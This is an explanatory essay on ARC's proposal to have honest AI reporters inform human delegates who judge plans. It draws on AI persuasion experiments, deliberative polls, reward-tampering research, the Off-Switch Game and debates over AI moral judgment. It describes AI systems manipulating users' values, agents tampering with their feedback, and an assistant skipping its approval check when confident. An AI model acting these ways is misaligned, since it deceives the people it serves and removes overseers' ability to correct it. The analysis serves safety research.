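People can draw their own conclusions from quotations, but a persuader selects facts to lead them to a particular one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes AI persuasive, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. In each conversation, the model was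 instructed to persuade the participant on one of 707 issues.

The experimenters also assigned each model a strategy at random. Some were instructed to tell stories, some to appeal to the person's moral values, and some to concentrate on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the information the model had about the person added less than half a point.

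Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.76, and each extra claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The correlation is uncertain, since its 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, but the same pattern appeared when they compared models and training methods. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the differences in persuasion between all the conditions tested.

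When the models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. The researchers used another model to fact-check some 467,000 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But when a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent when it used other strategies. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent were inaccurate.

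The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the experimenters told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims had no detectable additional effect after controlling for the total number of claims. These findings suggest that an AI restricted to true statements could still change people's minds a great deal if it had enough true claims to make and chose the ones that favored its side. This is an inference, because no group in the experiments talked to a model that made only true claims.

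The later paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash prizes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI moved it by about 14.

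The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether length and speed mattered, the experimenters made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. The AI then made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

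The same kind of system, with the same aim, led people to different judgments depending on how much it told them and how fast. The experiment can't show which mattered more. Perhaps each claim persuaded people a little, or a longer list was more likely to include the one argument that a given person found convincing. People may also have taken the number of arguments as a sign that the case was strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

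Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. ELK would improve on this by removing the false claims, but it would not make people better at noticing when a true account is one-sided.

The AI in both sets of experiments had a side to argue for. An honest reporter that answers only the questions put to it has no such goal, and these results don't show that it would push people in any particular direction. It might still influence them by accident. If the AI can describe plan A in 40 clear facts and plan B in only ten, because plan B is simpler, Nora may find the case for plan A stronger just because it is longer. Limiting the length and speed of reports would take little effort, and the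 results with the slowed-down AI suggest it might help.

In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 percent more than reading a 200-word argument it had written. ELK works through questions and answers, so it is closer to conversation, although the person asking would have more control over the subject than the participants had.

Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect in the 2026 study had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is fairly reassuring for political opinions but less so for approving a plan, because an AI can act on the approval the same day, before the effect fades. The study also measured an immediate action by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared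 with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

### What a weekend of discussion does

In the late 1980s the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues began to develop the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies and discusses the issues, and then answers the same survey again. The poll is meant to show what the public would think if people had the time and opportunity to consider an issue properly, which is close to what ARC needs from an informed judge.

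*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of *America in One Room*, a poll held in Dallas in September 2019. The participants, 526 registered voters, met from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime. Their briefing materials gave arguments for and against 47 policy proposals and had been checked by an advisory committee with differing views. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators who did not share their own opinions, and then questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Participants recorded their final views privately. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey twice without taking part.

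Some opinions changed enormously.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protections for immigrants who came illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin a trade agreement with Pacific countries | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

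Views in the control group hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized between the parties, and on 22 of these the average positions of Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. Participants' feelings toward the other party also warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale.

Briefing materials alone do not explain why people change their opinions in deliberative polls. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier polls separated the parts of the process, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin told Colorado Politics (2026) that people who truly deliberate acquire information, but also gain access to arguments on both sides and come to a considered judgment about them. By this account, a citizen who reads the facts at home and one who also discusses them with a dozen strangers may disagree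 afterward, though both know the facts.

This seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments, where a few minutes of factual claims changed opinions substantially. This may be partly because the AI's claims all supported one side, while balanced materials give some people reasons to move one way and others reasons to move the other, so the average may not change. The AI also argued with people directly, which a booklet cannot do. If this explanation is right, an honest and balanced report from an AI might change fewer minds than its designers or critics expect, and people would need more than the report to reconsider a plan.

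The poll is stronger evidence for the reader's objection than for any particular remedy. It shows that people's informed opinions depend on who they are with, how much time they have and whether they can argue. It doesn't establish that participants were closer to the truth on Sunday than on Thursday, because judging most of the proposals depends partly on values and there is no agreed answer. A different committee might also have chosen other arguments and changed opinions in other ways.

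People need time to form considered opinions. In Dallas, participants had a 90-minute session in small groups and another with experts on each of five subject areas, a total of 15 hours, or about 19 minutes per proposal. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that participants in a later poll on democratic reform deliberated for 12 hours, over a weekend or a few weekday evenings. An AI could save some of that time by finding facts quickly, but it could hardly weigh those facts for people without also giving them the verdict.

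The changed opinions may not last, either. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants in the Dallas poll ultimately went back to their old views. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects faded, but that voting intentions more than a year later still differed sharply from those of the control group. Either way, an AI seeking a participant's informed opinion about refugees would have had to decide whether to ask her on Sunday or a year later. If she returned to her old view, she may have forgotten good arguments, or the weekend may have changed her mind more than she really wanted.

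ARC's procedure could leave this choice to the person concerned. Before she hears about any plan, Nora could say how she wants to be informed. She might ask for the case for and against each plan at equal length, with no recommendation, and then an evening with her sister and a night's sleep before she answers. Another person might prefer a page of figures and no discussion, and could reach a different verdict on the same plans. The AI would still report facts to both, but each would have chosen the conditions under which they judge those facts.

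## Influences on human judgment that the model does not report

Nora can decide how she wants to hear about a plan, but she can't choose everything that will influence her before she judges it. ARC's procedure passes each decision to a later self, so anyone who can influence that later self can influence the decision. ARC calls the hardest version of this problem subtle manipulation, which changes a person's later conclusions without leaving anything she would recognize as wrong.

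When Nora looks at herself 24 hours from now, she can tell that she has eaten and hasn't been shot, but not whether a clever acquaintance has talked her into a position she wouldn't really endorse. Christiano and colleagues also give a more exotic example, a virus that completely changes her long-term values but has few observable short-term effects.

### Why honest answers miss it

Narrow elicitation separates causes that Nora understands from everything else. She doesn't know how a short advertisement affects what she will care about in five years, so the effect is noise to her. If she asks why her values changed, the model may answer "for reasons you don't understand". That answer would be honest whether somebody chose the advertisement to change her or she changed by chance.

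She can't reject every plan that gets this answer, because many things in an ordinary life have causes she doesn't understand. Unlike in plan C, the ordinary explanation for her looking well is true here. She ate, slept and saw her sister, and she also watched an advertisement.

Nora could ask a more direct question, such as "Did anyone choose this advertisement to change my values?" That might expose a human marketer. It would help less against her own AI, whose search may favor a plan that includes the advertisement only because such plans score well, without anything resembling a person's intention.

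A more ambitious form of ELK could address this by having the model report whether something Nora would disapprove of has influenced her decision, but Christiano and colleagues think the methods they studied probably can't achieve that. They would rather avoid asking the AI about manipulation and rely on manipulation being rare by default, since it happens only when somebody selects their actions very carefully.

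### Averaging over possible selves

In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement for its effect on the viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends her time making them. Nobody who examines her reasoning can find a mistake. If her conclusions define the AI's goal, the AI should help her make paperclips and has no incentive to warn her about the advertisement.

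Before she watches the advertisement, however, she could choose to watch many others instead. She doesn't know how any of them would affect her values, so she has no strong preference among them and would be equally willing to trust each of the later selves they lead to. Almost all of those selves think a world of paperclips is pretty bad. ARC therefore proposes to judge the outcome by averaging over the possible worlds that look equally good to her now.

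ARC leaves the details open, but the simplest version is a plain average. Let *n* be the number of worlds between which Nora is indifferent today, and let *sᵢ(w)* be the score, from 0 to 1, that her later self in world *i* gives to an outcome *w*. The outcome's final score is then

*S(w) = (s₁(w) + s₂(w) + … + sₙ(w)) / n.*

Suppose Nora might see any one of 1,000 advertisements, and only one of them would lead her to endorse a world of paperclips. If the Nora who saw that advertisement is the only judge, the outcome scores 1. If all 1,000 versions of Nora judge it and the other 999 give it 0, the average is 0.001. Nora doesn't need to know how the advertisement works, or even that anyone tried to manipulate her.

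To win under this rule, the marketer would have to convert a large share of Nora's possible selves. Suppose an ordinary future gets 0.7 from every Nora who hasn't been converted and 0 from every Nora who has. Paperclips then beat the ordinary future only if at least 412 of the 1,000 advertisements convert her. This protection depends on the upper limit on scores. If a single converted Nora could give paperclips a score of a million, their average would be 1,000 and she would outweigh all the others.

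The average treats a rare good idea the same as a rare bad one. Suppose one book in 1,000 would convince Nora that fish can suffer, and the others don't mention fish. A plan that protects fish at some expense might also score 0.001. This may do less damage than it seems to, because good arguments can usually reach a person by several routes. If Nora missed the book, she might hear the same argument from a friend within five years, but she would be unlikely to develop a passion for paperclips without the advertisement. The remedy works to the extent that people reach sound conclusions from many starting points.

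### The atmosphere counterexample

Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which people reach sound conclusions from only one starting point. Humans are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose slightly different air causes no obvious or immediate problem but slowly drives people mad. By the time their thinking has changed, their conclusions are so far from present experience that an outside observer can't see what went wrong.

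Nora doesn't know how the air affects her, so she is indifferent between 1,000 possible atmospheres. In 999 of them, she slowly becomes deranged and comes to think a world of paperclips is wonderful. The other is normal air, in which she stays sane and rates that world 0.

| Case | Score from the one exceptional self | Average over all 1,000 selves |
|---|---|---|
| One advertisement converts her to paperclips | 1 | 0.001 |
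| One atmosphere keeps her sane | 0 | 0.999 |

The rule that protected her from the marketer now favors the deranged view, because it doesn't distinguish unusual conclusions caused by manipulation from those that result from a condition human reasoning needs. If each atmosphere produced a different obsession, no obsession would win, but the sane view would also count for only a thousandth of the total.

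ARC's fix is to presume that the average is right but let arguments overturn that presumption. One such argument is that a particular situation is the most likely to yield good results because it most resembles the environment humans have historically lived in. The AI could reason that people should, where possible, keep living under the kinds of conditions they are adapted to, without having to understand why strange air drives people mad.

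The patch could be to use unequal weights in the average. If normal air counts 999 times as much as each of the other atmospheres, the world of paperclips still scores 0.5. To lower the score to 0.01, normal air would have to count about 99,000 times as much. The result for the advertisements stays the same if all 1,000 are equally ordinary, since they would all have the same weight.

ARC deliberately gives no special weight to what would have happened if nobody had consulted the AI. Other sophisticated agents may already be manipulating people in that scenario, so a rule that favored that outcome could protect the marketer's advertisement.

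### Whether the patch takes value judgments

The presumption in favor of historical conditions seems almost purely factual when applied to air. Chemists can measure how much oxygen a mixture contains, and biologists know roughly what humans have breathed. But people also think under social conditions, and historically these were often bad. For most of history, hardly anyone could read. Suppose that only one upbringing in 1,000 includes school, and that the women who went to school conclude that girls should choose whom they marry, while the others conclude that their fathers should. Averaging over these upbringings favors letting fathers choose, and so does the presumption in favor of historical conditions.

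Most people today would trust the educated women more, because they think school improves judgment and strange air damages it. ARC's procedure asks people to make this kind of judgment about whom to trust with a decision. The AI could report how each condition differs from familiar ones and what happens to people who live in it, such as whether they forget names or stop seeing their friends. People could then decide for themselves how much to trust each group.

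That works for effects people can recognize, but the harm in ARC's example is too slow and subtle for that. The AI would have to judge which new conditions are most like the old ones, and conditions can be alike in countless respects. If it compared only air and food, it would call a new school harmless, but if it also compared what people learn, it might call the school a dangerous change. Somebody has to decide which differences matter for good thinking. People could decide in advance for the changes they foresee, but the AI would have to extend their rule to the rest.

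Christiano and colleagues think fairly simple reasoning could be enough at first, because no intelligent opponent is trying to defeat it. They see the problem as a general challenge for humanity from accelerating technology rather than part of alignment itself. An uncertain AI could act conservatively by isolating people from some kinds of change or agreeing with other AI systems to change things slowly. Isolation also requires a value judgment. If an AI keeps Nora away from a new political movement, either the AI or someone instructing it has decided that the movement is more like strange air than school.

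### Keeping the judges out of the world they judge

The manipulator may also be Nora's own AI. If plans are judged by how happy future people will be with the result, the AI might find it much easier to change those people than to make money for Nora in a competitive economy. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) relates failures of this kind to Goodhart's law, which holds roughly that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

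ARC's safeguard is to have people from one possible future judge a different one. Suppose the AI can either build up Nora's savings or make her content with whatever she has. The scores out of 100 might be as follows.

| Who judges | Savings plan | Contentment plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nora after the savings plan | 70 | 10 |
| Nora after the contentment plan | 100 | 100 |

If each Nora scores the world she lives in, contentment beats savings by 100 to 70. If each scores only the other's world, savings win by 100 to 10. The AI has made the second Nora easy to please, but here that raises only the score of savings, the plan the AI was trying to avoid.

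The result changes if the AI makes one Nora a fanatic who adores the contentment plan and gives every other plan 0. With only two judges, the savings plan would get 0 from the fanatic, and the contentment plan would win with 10. Adding judges solves this. If there are 1,000 possible worlds with one Nora in each, and only one is a fanatic, the savings plan averages about 69.9 from the Noras outside it, while the contentment plan still averages 10. Also, in ARC's chain of delegates, a fanatic would become a judge only if an earlier Nora trusted her.

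*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a forum post on AI control, draws the same distinction between "engineered fanatics" and "yes-men" who agree to anything, and suggests testing for manipulation by making small changes to the AI's goal. If the designers make a high score slightly easier to reach with staples than with paperclips, an AI that can influence people's values may produce lovers of staples instead of lovers of paperclips. People's final values would then depend on a detail of the AI's scoring, which suggests manipulation. The test fails for yes-men, because an AI would want people to agree with everything under almost any scoring. ARC's separation of judges deals easily with yes-men, so combining the two ideas might work better than using either alone.

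### What experiments on decoupled feedback add

Christiano and colleagues describe their safeguard as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt proposed in 2018. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is rewarded for its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. In the decoupled version, the agent learns from feedback about actions other than the one it has just taken, or situations other than the one it has just brought about. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as feedback on hypotheticals.

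A later version comes from DeepMind's *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which starts from a digital assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is. The assistant may learn to make him easier to satisfy, for instance by turning him into someone who gives high ratings. In the paper's method, the agent picks two actions independently at each step. It carries out one, asks the user about the other, and learns only from his answer.

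Suppose the user's honest rating is 1 for useful work and 0 for flattery, but flattery puts him in such a good mood that he rates everything 5 points higher. An ordinary agent asks about whatever it has just done, so it gets a rating of 1 for work and 5 for flattery. A decoupled agent that flatters half the time gets an average rating of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 when it asks about work and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 when it asks about flattery. The good mood raises both averages equally, so work still rates one point higher.

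Uesato and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to tamper if tampering shifts all feedback by the same amount. In tests with neural networks in a simulated 3D environment, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while the decoupled agents did not and still did their task well. The method doesn't require the evaluator to recognize tampering. ARC wants the same property because Nora can't recognize subtle manipulation.

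The guarantee doesn't cover the creation of fanatics. Suppose flattery raises only the user's rating of flattery, again by 5 points. If the agent flatters with probability *p*, the average rating for flattery is 5*p*, while the rating for work stays at 1. Flattery is rated higher than work whenever *p* is above 0.2. Below that, decoupling still protects the user, much as averaging protects Nora when few advertisements can convert her. No method can handle every kind of corruption. For example, if tampering always replaced the feedback with the same number, the agent would learn nothing about what the user approves of.

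The proof also assumes that the user knows the environment well enough for his approval to reflect an action's long-term consequences. The experimenters used artificial approval that met this condition. Nora doesn't have that knowledge, so ARC gives her honest answers and a chain of better-informed delegates. A delegate in one future would learn about another future by asking the present AI what it predicts will happen there.

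Christiano and colleagues think this can probably work, but they expect serious complications, especially because the judge may have different preferences from anyone in the world she is judging. A Nora who has moved to the coast may give a low score to a future in which she stayed in town, even if the Nora in that future is happy for good reasons. Her opinion is harder to manipulate because she doesn't live there, but for the same reason she may not understand what makes that life good.

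### Answers about what would have happened otherwise

Averaging requires the AI to predict how Nora would have turned out in worlds that won't occur. This is fairly easy when the worlds differ only in what the AI does, because it already predicts the consequences of many possible actions. It is much harder when other agents also choose between options. To protect Nora from the marketer, the AI has to account for what he could have done as well as what he will do.

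To give the world of paperclips a score of 0.001, the AI must work out what Nora would think if the marketer had picked a different advertisement, even when it predicts with certainty that he will choose the paperclip one. An average weighted by the forecast probabilities would give that world a score of 1, because Nora would have a 100 percent chance of seeing the paperclip advertisement.

The result depends on which alternatives are included in the average. The 1,000 advertisements might be all those that fit into ten seconds, or only those that this marketer would seriously consider. In the second case, if 600 of them lead her to paperclips, the average is 0.6, and paperclips win. AI systems can already shift people's opinions in a few minutes of conversation, and a strong persuader may succeed with many scripts. The set should therefore include worlds in which nobody tries to persuade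 her, but ARC gives no rule for how much weight to give them.

A marketer could also try to end Nora's indifference between the worlds by paying her a pound to watch his advertisement, since she would slightly prefer the worlds in which she gets the pound. The AI could then compare only those worlds and vary the advertisement. In general, it would keep fixed everything she understands and cares about and vary the details that mean nothing to her. Those details depend on what she knows, so the average would be different if she had studied advertising.

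Nora's AI may also be less capable than her opponent. If it has no idea that he exists, it can't defend her. Christiano and colleagues think the AI is more likely to know that somebody is trying to influence her but be unable to work out the particular actions he considered. They hope that the general reasoning it uses to predict his success would also let it estimate what she would have thought without his influence. They call this plausible but far from certain.

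Solving narrow ELK may not provide these answers, just as it may not provide the conditional answers that the chain of delegates needs. Christiano and colleagues hadn't seen any other approach to alignment that needed such answers for similar reasons, so they couldn't tell whether existing philosophical work on the subject would help. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* raises a similar problem. It suggests basing an AI's goal on what people would have wanted if the AI hadn't changed them, but adds that it isn't fully clear how to define this.

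Experiments could provide part of what is missing. Advertisers can show different advertisements to randomly chosen groups and compare what people think afterward. The results are group averages, which suits ARC's remedy, and a large difference between one group and all the others would be suspicious. But a useful trial would have to follow people for years and include advertisements a capable opponent might devise, so its organizers would have to expose some participants to the manipulation they wanted to prevent.

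## What is given up by not asking the AI for value judgments

Even if nobody tries to manipulate Nora, an AI that only answers narrow questions will not tell her when she is making a moral mistake. Christiano and colleagues accept this drawback of ARC's division of labor, along with several related ones. How serious these drawbacks are depends on how far people can make up for them by asking better factual questions, and on what they would have to trust under other arrangements.

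### What people may never hear

The AI may notice a moral consideration that people have missed. Suppose Nora is thinking of investing in a shrimp farm, and her AI can predict that an injured shrimp will rub its wound and give up food to avoid another injury. An AI that gave moral advice might call this a reason not to invest. The AI in ARC's proposal would describe the behavior if Nora asked, but she probably won't ask unless she already suspects that shrimp matter.

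She can recover much of this with other questions. "What are the main published arguments against farming shrimp?" is a factual question, so she can learn about any moral argument people have already made. But she can't get an argument nobody has made yet. A Roman landowner with the same AI could have learned in detail how his slaves lived, but he would have found almost no writer who called for abolishing slavery.

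Christiano and colleagues also accept that people may have no way to ask about some important events. In 1850, for example, nobody could have asked whether a new paint was radioactive. But they could have asked whether the painters would be alive and well in 20 years, and a true answer would have protected the painters even if nobody understood the physics. Little is therefore lost if the event eventually causes a familiar kind of harm and people ask about a long enough period, but more is lost if the event matters morally without harming anyone they know to ask about.

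ARC's example of an alien form of life belongs in this second group. Waiting for later delegates to decide whether it matters does little harm as long as the AI can leave the aliens alone. But the AI is also supposed to gain flexible influence, and it might do so by mining a moon covered in slow-growing mats that react to each other in ways nobody understands. People today would probably think the mats don't matter morally. A cautious AI would mine somewhere else and accept the loss, but only if it foresaw that later people might care about the mats.

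Finally, ARC concedes that people's reflection may go no better than it would without AI, which is worrying given humanity's moral track record. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think this record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also discuss arguments that people have reason to distrust some of their values because of how natural selection shaped them. People's preference for their own group might be an example, since it could have helped their ancestors survive whether or not outsiders matter less. Nora's delegates would inherit the same instincts. An AI could keep the delegates alive and well informed for longer, which should help, but it would not tell them which instincts to distrust.

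### ARC's reasons for accepting the costs

One reason not to ask the AI for value judgments follows from ARC's restriction to unambiguous questions, though Christiano and colleagues don't state it in these terms. If the reporter says the diamond is in the vault when it is gone, anyone who learns what happened will agree that the answer was false, but two people who know everything that happened may still disagree about whether the reporter was right that plan A was better than plan B. A training method could therefore produce bad moral advice indefinitely without anyone noticing.

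Christiano and colleagues also expect people in the future to be better able to decide, because they will have had longer to think and could build any kind of AI that researchers might have considered building in 2021, including one that gives moral advice. ARC's arrangement would only delay such an AI until people had good reason to trust it.

People could even hand the decision over sooner, because ARC lets them choose a machine as their delegate. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI?* gives an argument for doing something similar. Its author used to think it very important to solve metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, before building transformative AI. Someone then pointed out that if people had an aligned AI at least as good at metaethics as they are, they could tell it to do that thinking for them, and the author mostly came to agree.

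Nora would have difficulty establishing that the machine's judgment is at least as good as hers. She could use narrow questions to learn how often its forecasts came true, whether it contradicted itself, and what happened to people who took its advice, but she would still have to judge for herself whether the advice was good. ARC's approach would let her take the risk of relying on the machine's judgment, but only if she chose to, whereas other arrangements build in some version of that risk from the beginning.

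### An AI that infers what people want

In an assistance game, the AI's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what the person says and does. Unlike Nora, the person doesn't have to examine and rate each plan. Researchers hope that the AI's uncertainty will also give it a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the best-known argument for this hope, the Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. In its example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent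 chance that she will approve, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average. A refusal is worth 0, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if Alice approves the booking exactly when it would not make her worse off, then asking her first is never worse for Rob than acting at once. Asking is strictly better if Rob thinks the booking could either help or harm her.

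Neth's objection is that Alice's answer may be misleading. Rob may mishear her, or she may lie about what she wants, even to herself. Let ε be the probability that her answer doesn't match her real preference, and suppose Rob is now more confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Asking then has an expected value of

*0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.*

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob should not ask if ε is above about 1.2 percent. For the less confident Rob, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking at once is worth 10.

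| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Book at once | Ask, if answers are always right | Rob stops asking if more than this share of answers mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |

People might therefore lose control exactly when the AI is confident, even if it is wrong. Neth adds that an AI might not value learning about people's preferences. The usual proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An AI may sometimes prefer not to learn if it gives extra weight to the worst case or recognizes that its own updating could go wrong, and exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

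People who rely on an assistance game have to trust the AI's starting beliefs, its way of making decisions and its theory of how their words relate to what they want. ARC's arrangement requires less trust in that theory, because Nora's rating of a plan counts even if the AI thinks she is fooling herself. The AI still has to predict the ratings that delegates who don't exist yet would give, and it may get those wrong. Because the arrangement accepts Nora's ratings as she gives them, it can also miss something that an AI in an assistance game might notice, such as that she approves of a hotel only out of politeness.

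The AI in an assistance game might also have an incentive to change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Neth mentions this worry but sets it aside. ARC tries to remove that incentive by having people in one possible future judge a different possible future, and the Off-Switch Game has no such safeguard.

### An AI trained to hold good values

Developers can also try to give the AI good values of its own. Anthropic describes the character it hopes to give its Claude models in Claude's constitution, released in January 2026. It explains there that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to relying on rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and may lead to bad results when followed rigidly. If this worked, the model could mention the shrimp without being asked.

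In the constitution, Anthropic also worries that an AI trained only to conform to instructions or values from some outside source would have no other ethical grounding if it ever stopped conforming. A version of this worry applies to ARC's arrangement. If the reporter wrongly labels plan C harmless, the search for plans may select it, and nothing else in the AI would block it. An AI that cared about Nora might refuse to carry the plan out.

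To rely on this approach, people have to trust that training produced the intended values and that they will hold up in unfamiliar situations. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the fear that machine learning will instead produce a mix of inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards in training. In more powerful systems, or on inputs unlike the training data, those drives could lead to catastrophe. According to the essay, this concern is serious but less worrying than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe, especially for AI systems of intermediate capability.

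ELK has a similar problem, because two reporters that behave identically in training can differ later. With a reporter, though, the error is a false statement about a fact, such as whether a diamond is still in the vault. If training produces slightly wrong values, the error may look like a reasonable moral opinion, and people may come to share it.

People also have to trust whoever chose the values, in this case the staff of one company. ARC's arrangement would still have to rely on developers to choose thresholds and label examples, but not to write down what a good life is.

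In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgment, because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Neither Anthropic nor ARC has a reliable way to verify an AI's values, so both want people to be able to overrule it. But Anthropic still wants the AI to have moral views and express them.

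### AI help with moral philosophy

A more ambitious approach would use AI to work out the answers to moral questions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build an AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. The essay also argues that AI is likely to get closer to those answers than humans do, even if it doesn't reach them.

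Bentham's Bulldog admits that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but points out that people seem to know many unverifiable things, such as that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution did not select humans for being right about philosophy, so an AI trained for it might do better. It could also work quickly, since philosophy needs few experiments.

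The essay describes two plans for building such an AI. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. This works only if each generation can recognize philosophy better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people often can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. But even if each generation had a 95 percent chance of picking a real improvement, and the errors were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be only about 60 percent.

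A 2026 Forethought podcast episode raises further doubts about this plan. It discusses whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and its host, Fin Moorhouse, is skeptical that repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The episode also covers the risk that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. For example, graders in ancient Rome might well have marked down an AI that argued for abolishing slavery.

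The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs that reason by different rules, such as giving more or less weight to intuitions or simple theories. They would test these AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, then ask the best performers moral questions.

This is an attractive way to use the available evidence, but it depends on the kind of generalization that makes ELK difficult. Two sets of rules might do equally well in mathematics and forecasting and still give different answers about whether shrimp matter morally. With the SmartVault, somebody could in principle open the display case and see which reporter was right, but there may be no similar test for moral answers. Bentham's Bulldog recognizes that good reasoning may not be enough if the AI starts from the wrong moral intuitions,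 and suggests trusting different methods where their answers agree. But agreement is weak evidence if the intuitions behind all the methods come from the same human writing.

Either plan requires trusting that skill at checkable questions, or at impressing philosophers, carries over to moral questions. The facts-only arrangement avoids this assumption as long as people choose human delegates, though each delegate still has to recognize good judgment in the next. Nora can partly rely on familiar signs, such as whether her later self still listens to her sister. She has fewer signs when the candidate is a machine whose reasoning she can't follow.

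### Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

ARC's hope depends on people eventually becoming wise enough to decide what they want. The computer engineer Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography and digital currency, has argued for years that this may be one of the hardest parts of making AI go well. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for humans. He lists five ways in which people might get them:

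1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before space colonization, and people think for thousands or millions of years.
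5. AI systems obey their users, and enough users care about philosophy. Their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have found the answers.

Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on every route because of competition, the difficulty of coordinating, and the weaknesses of human judgment. The fifth route is close to ARC's plan, and he wrote about what he calls "human safety problems" partly in reply to it.

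Dai bases part of his reply on a comparison with machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. He suspects that human values similarly make sense only in a small range of situations and produce almost random judgments outside it. Even a well-meaning AI could give people power so quickly, or put them in such strange circumstances, that their moral development can't keep up. In trying to learn what they most want, it may in effect search for cases that exploit flaws in their judgment. It might also sincerely offer them moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepts that people's intuition and explicit reasoning can sometimes correct each other, but he notes that both may also err in the same direction.

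People may use AI to deliberately change someone else's values, and Dai thinks attackers have an advantage. An attacker can easily measure whether a target has adopted the desired values, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. Someone already certain of her values can tell her AI to block every message that might change them. ARC wants delegates who are still open to learning, so they can't do that. Averaging over Nora's possible selves gives her only partial protection.

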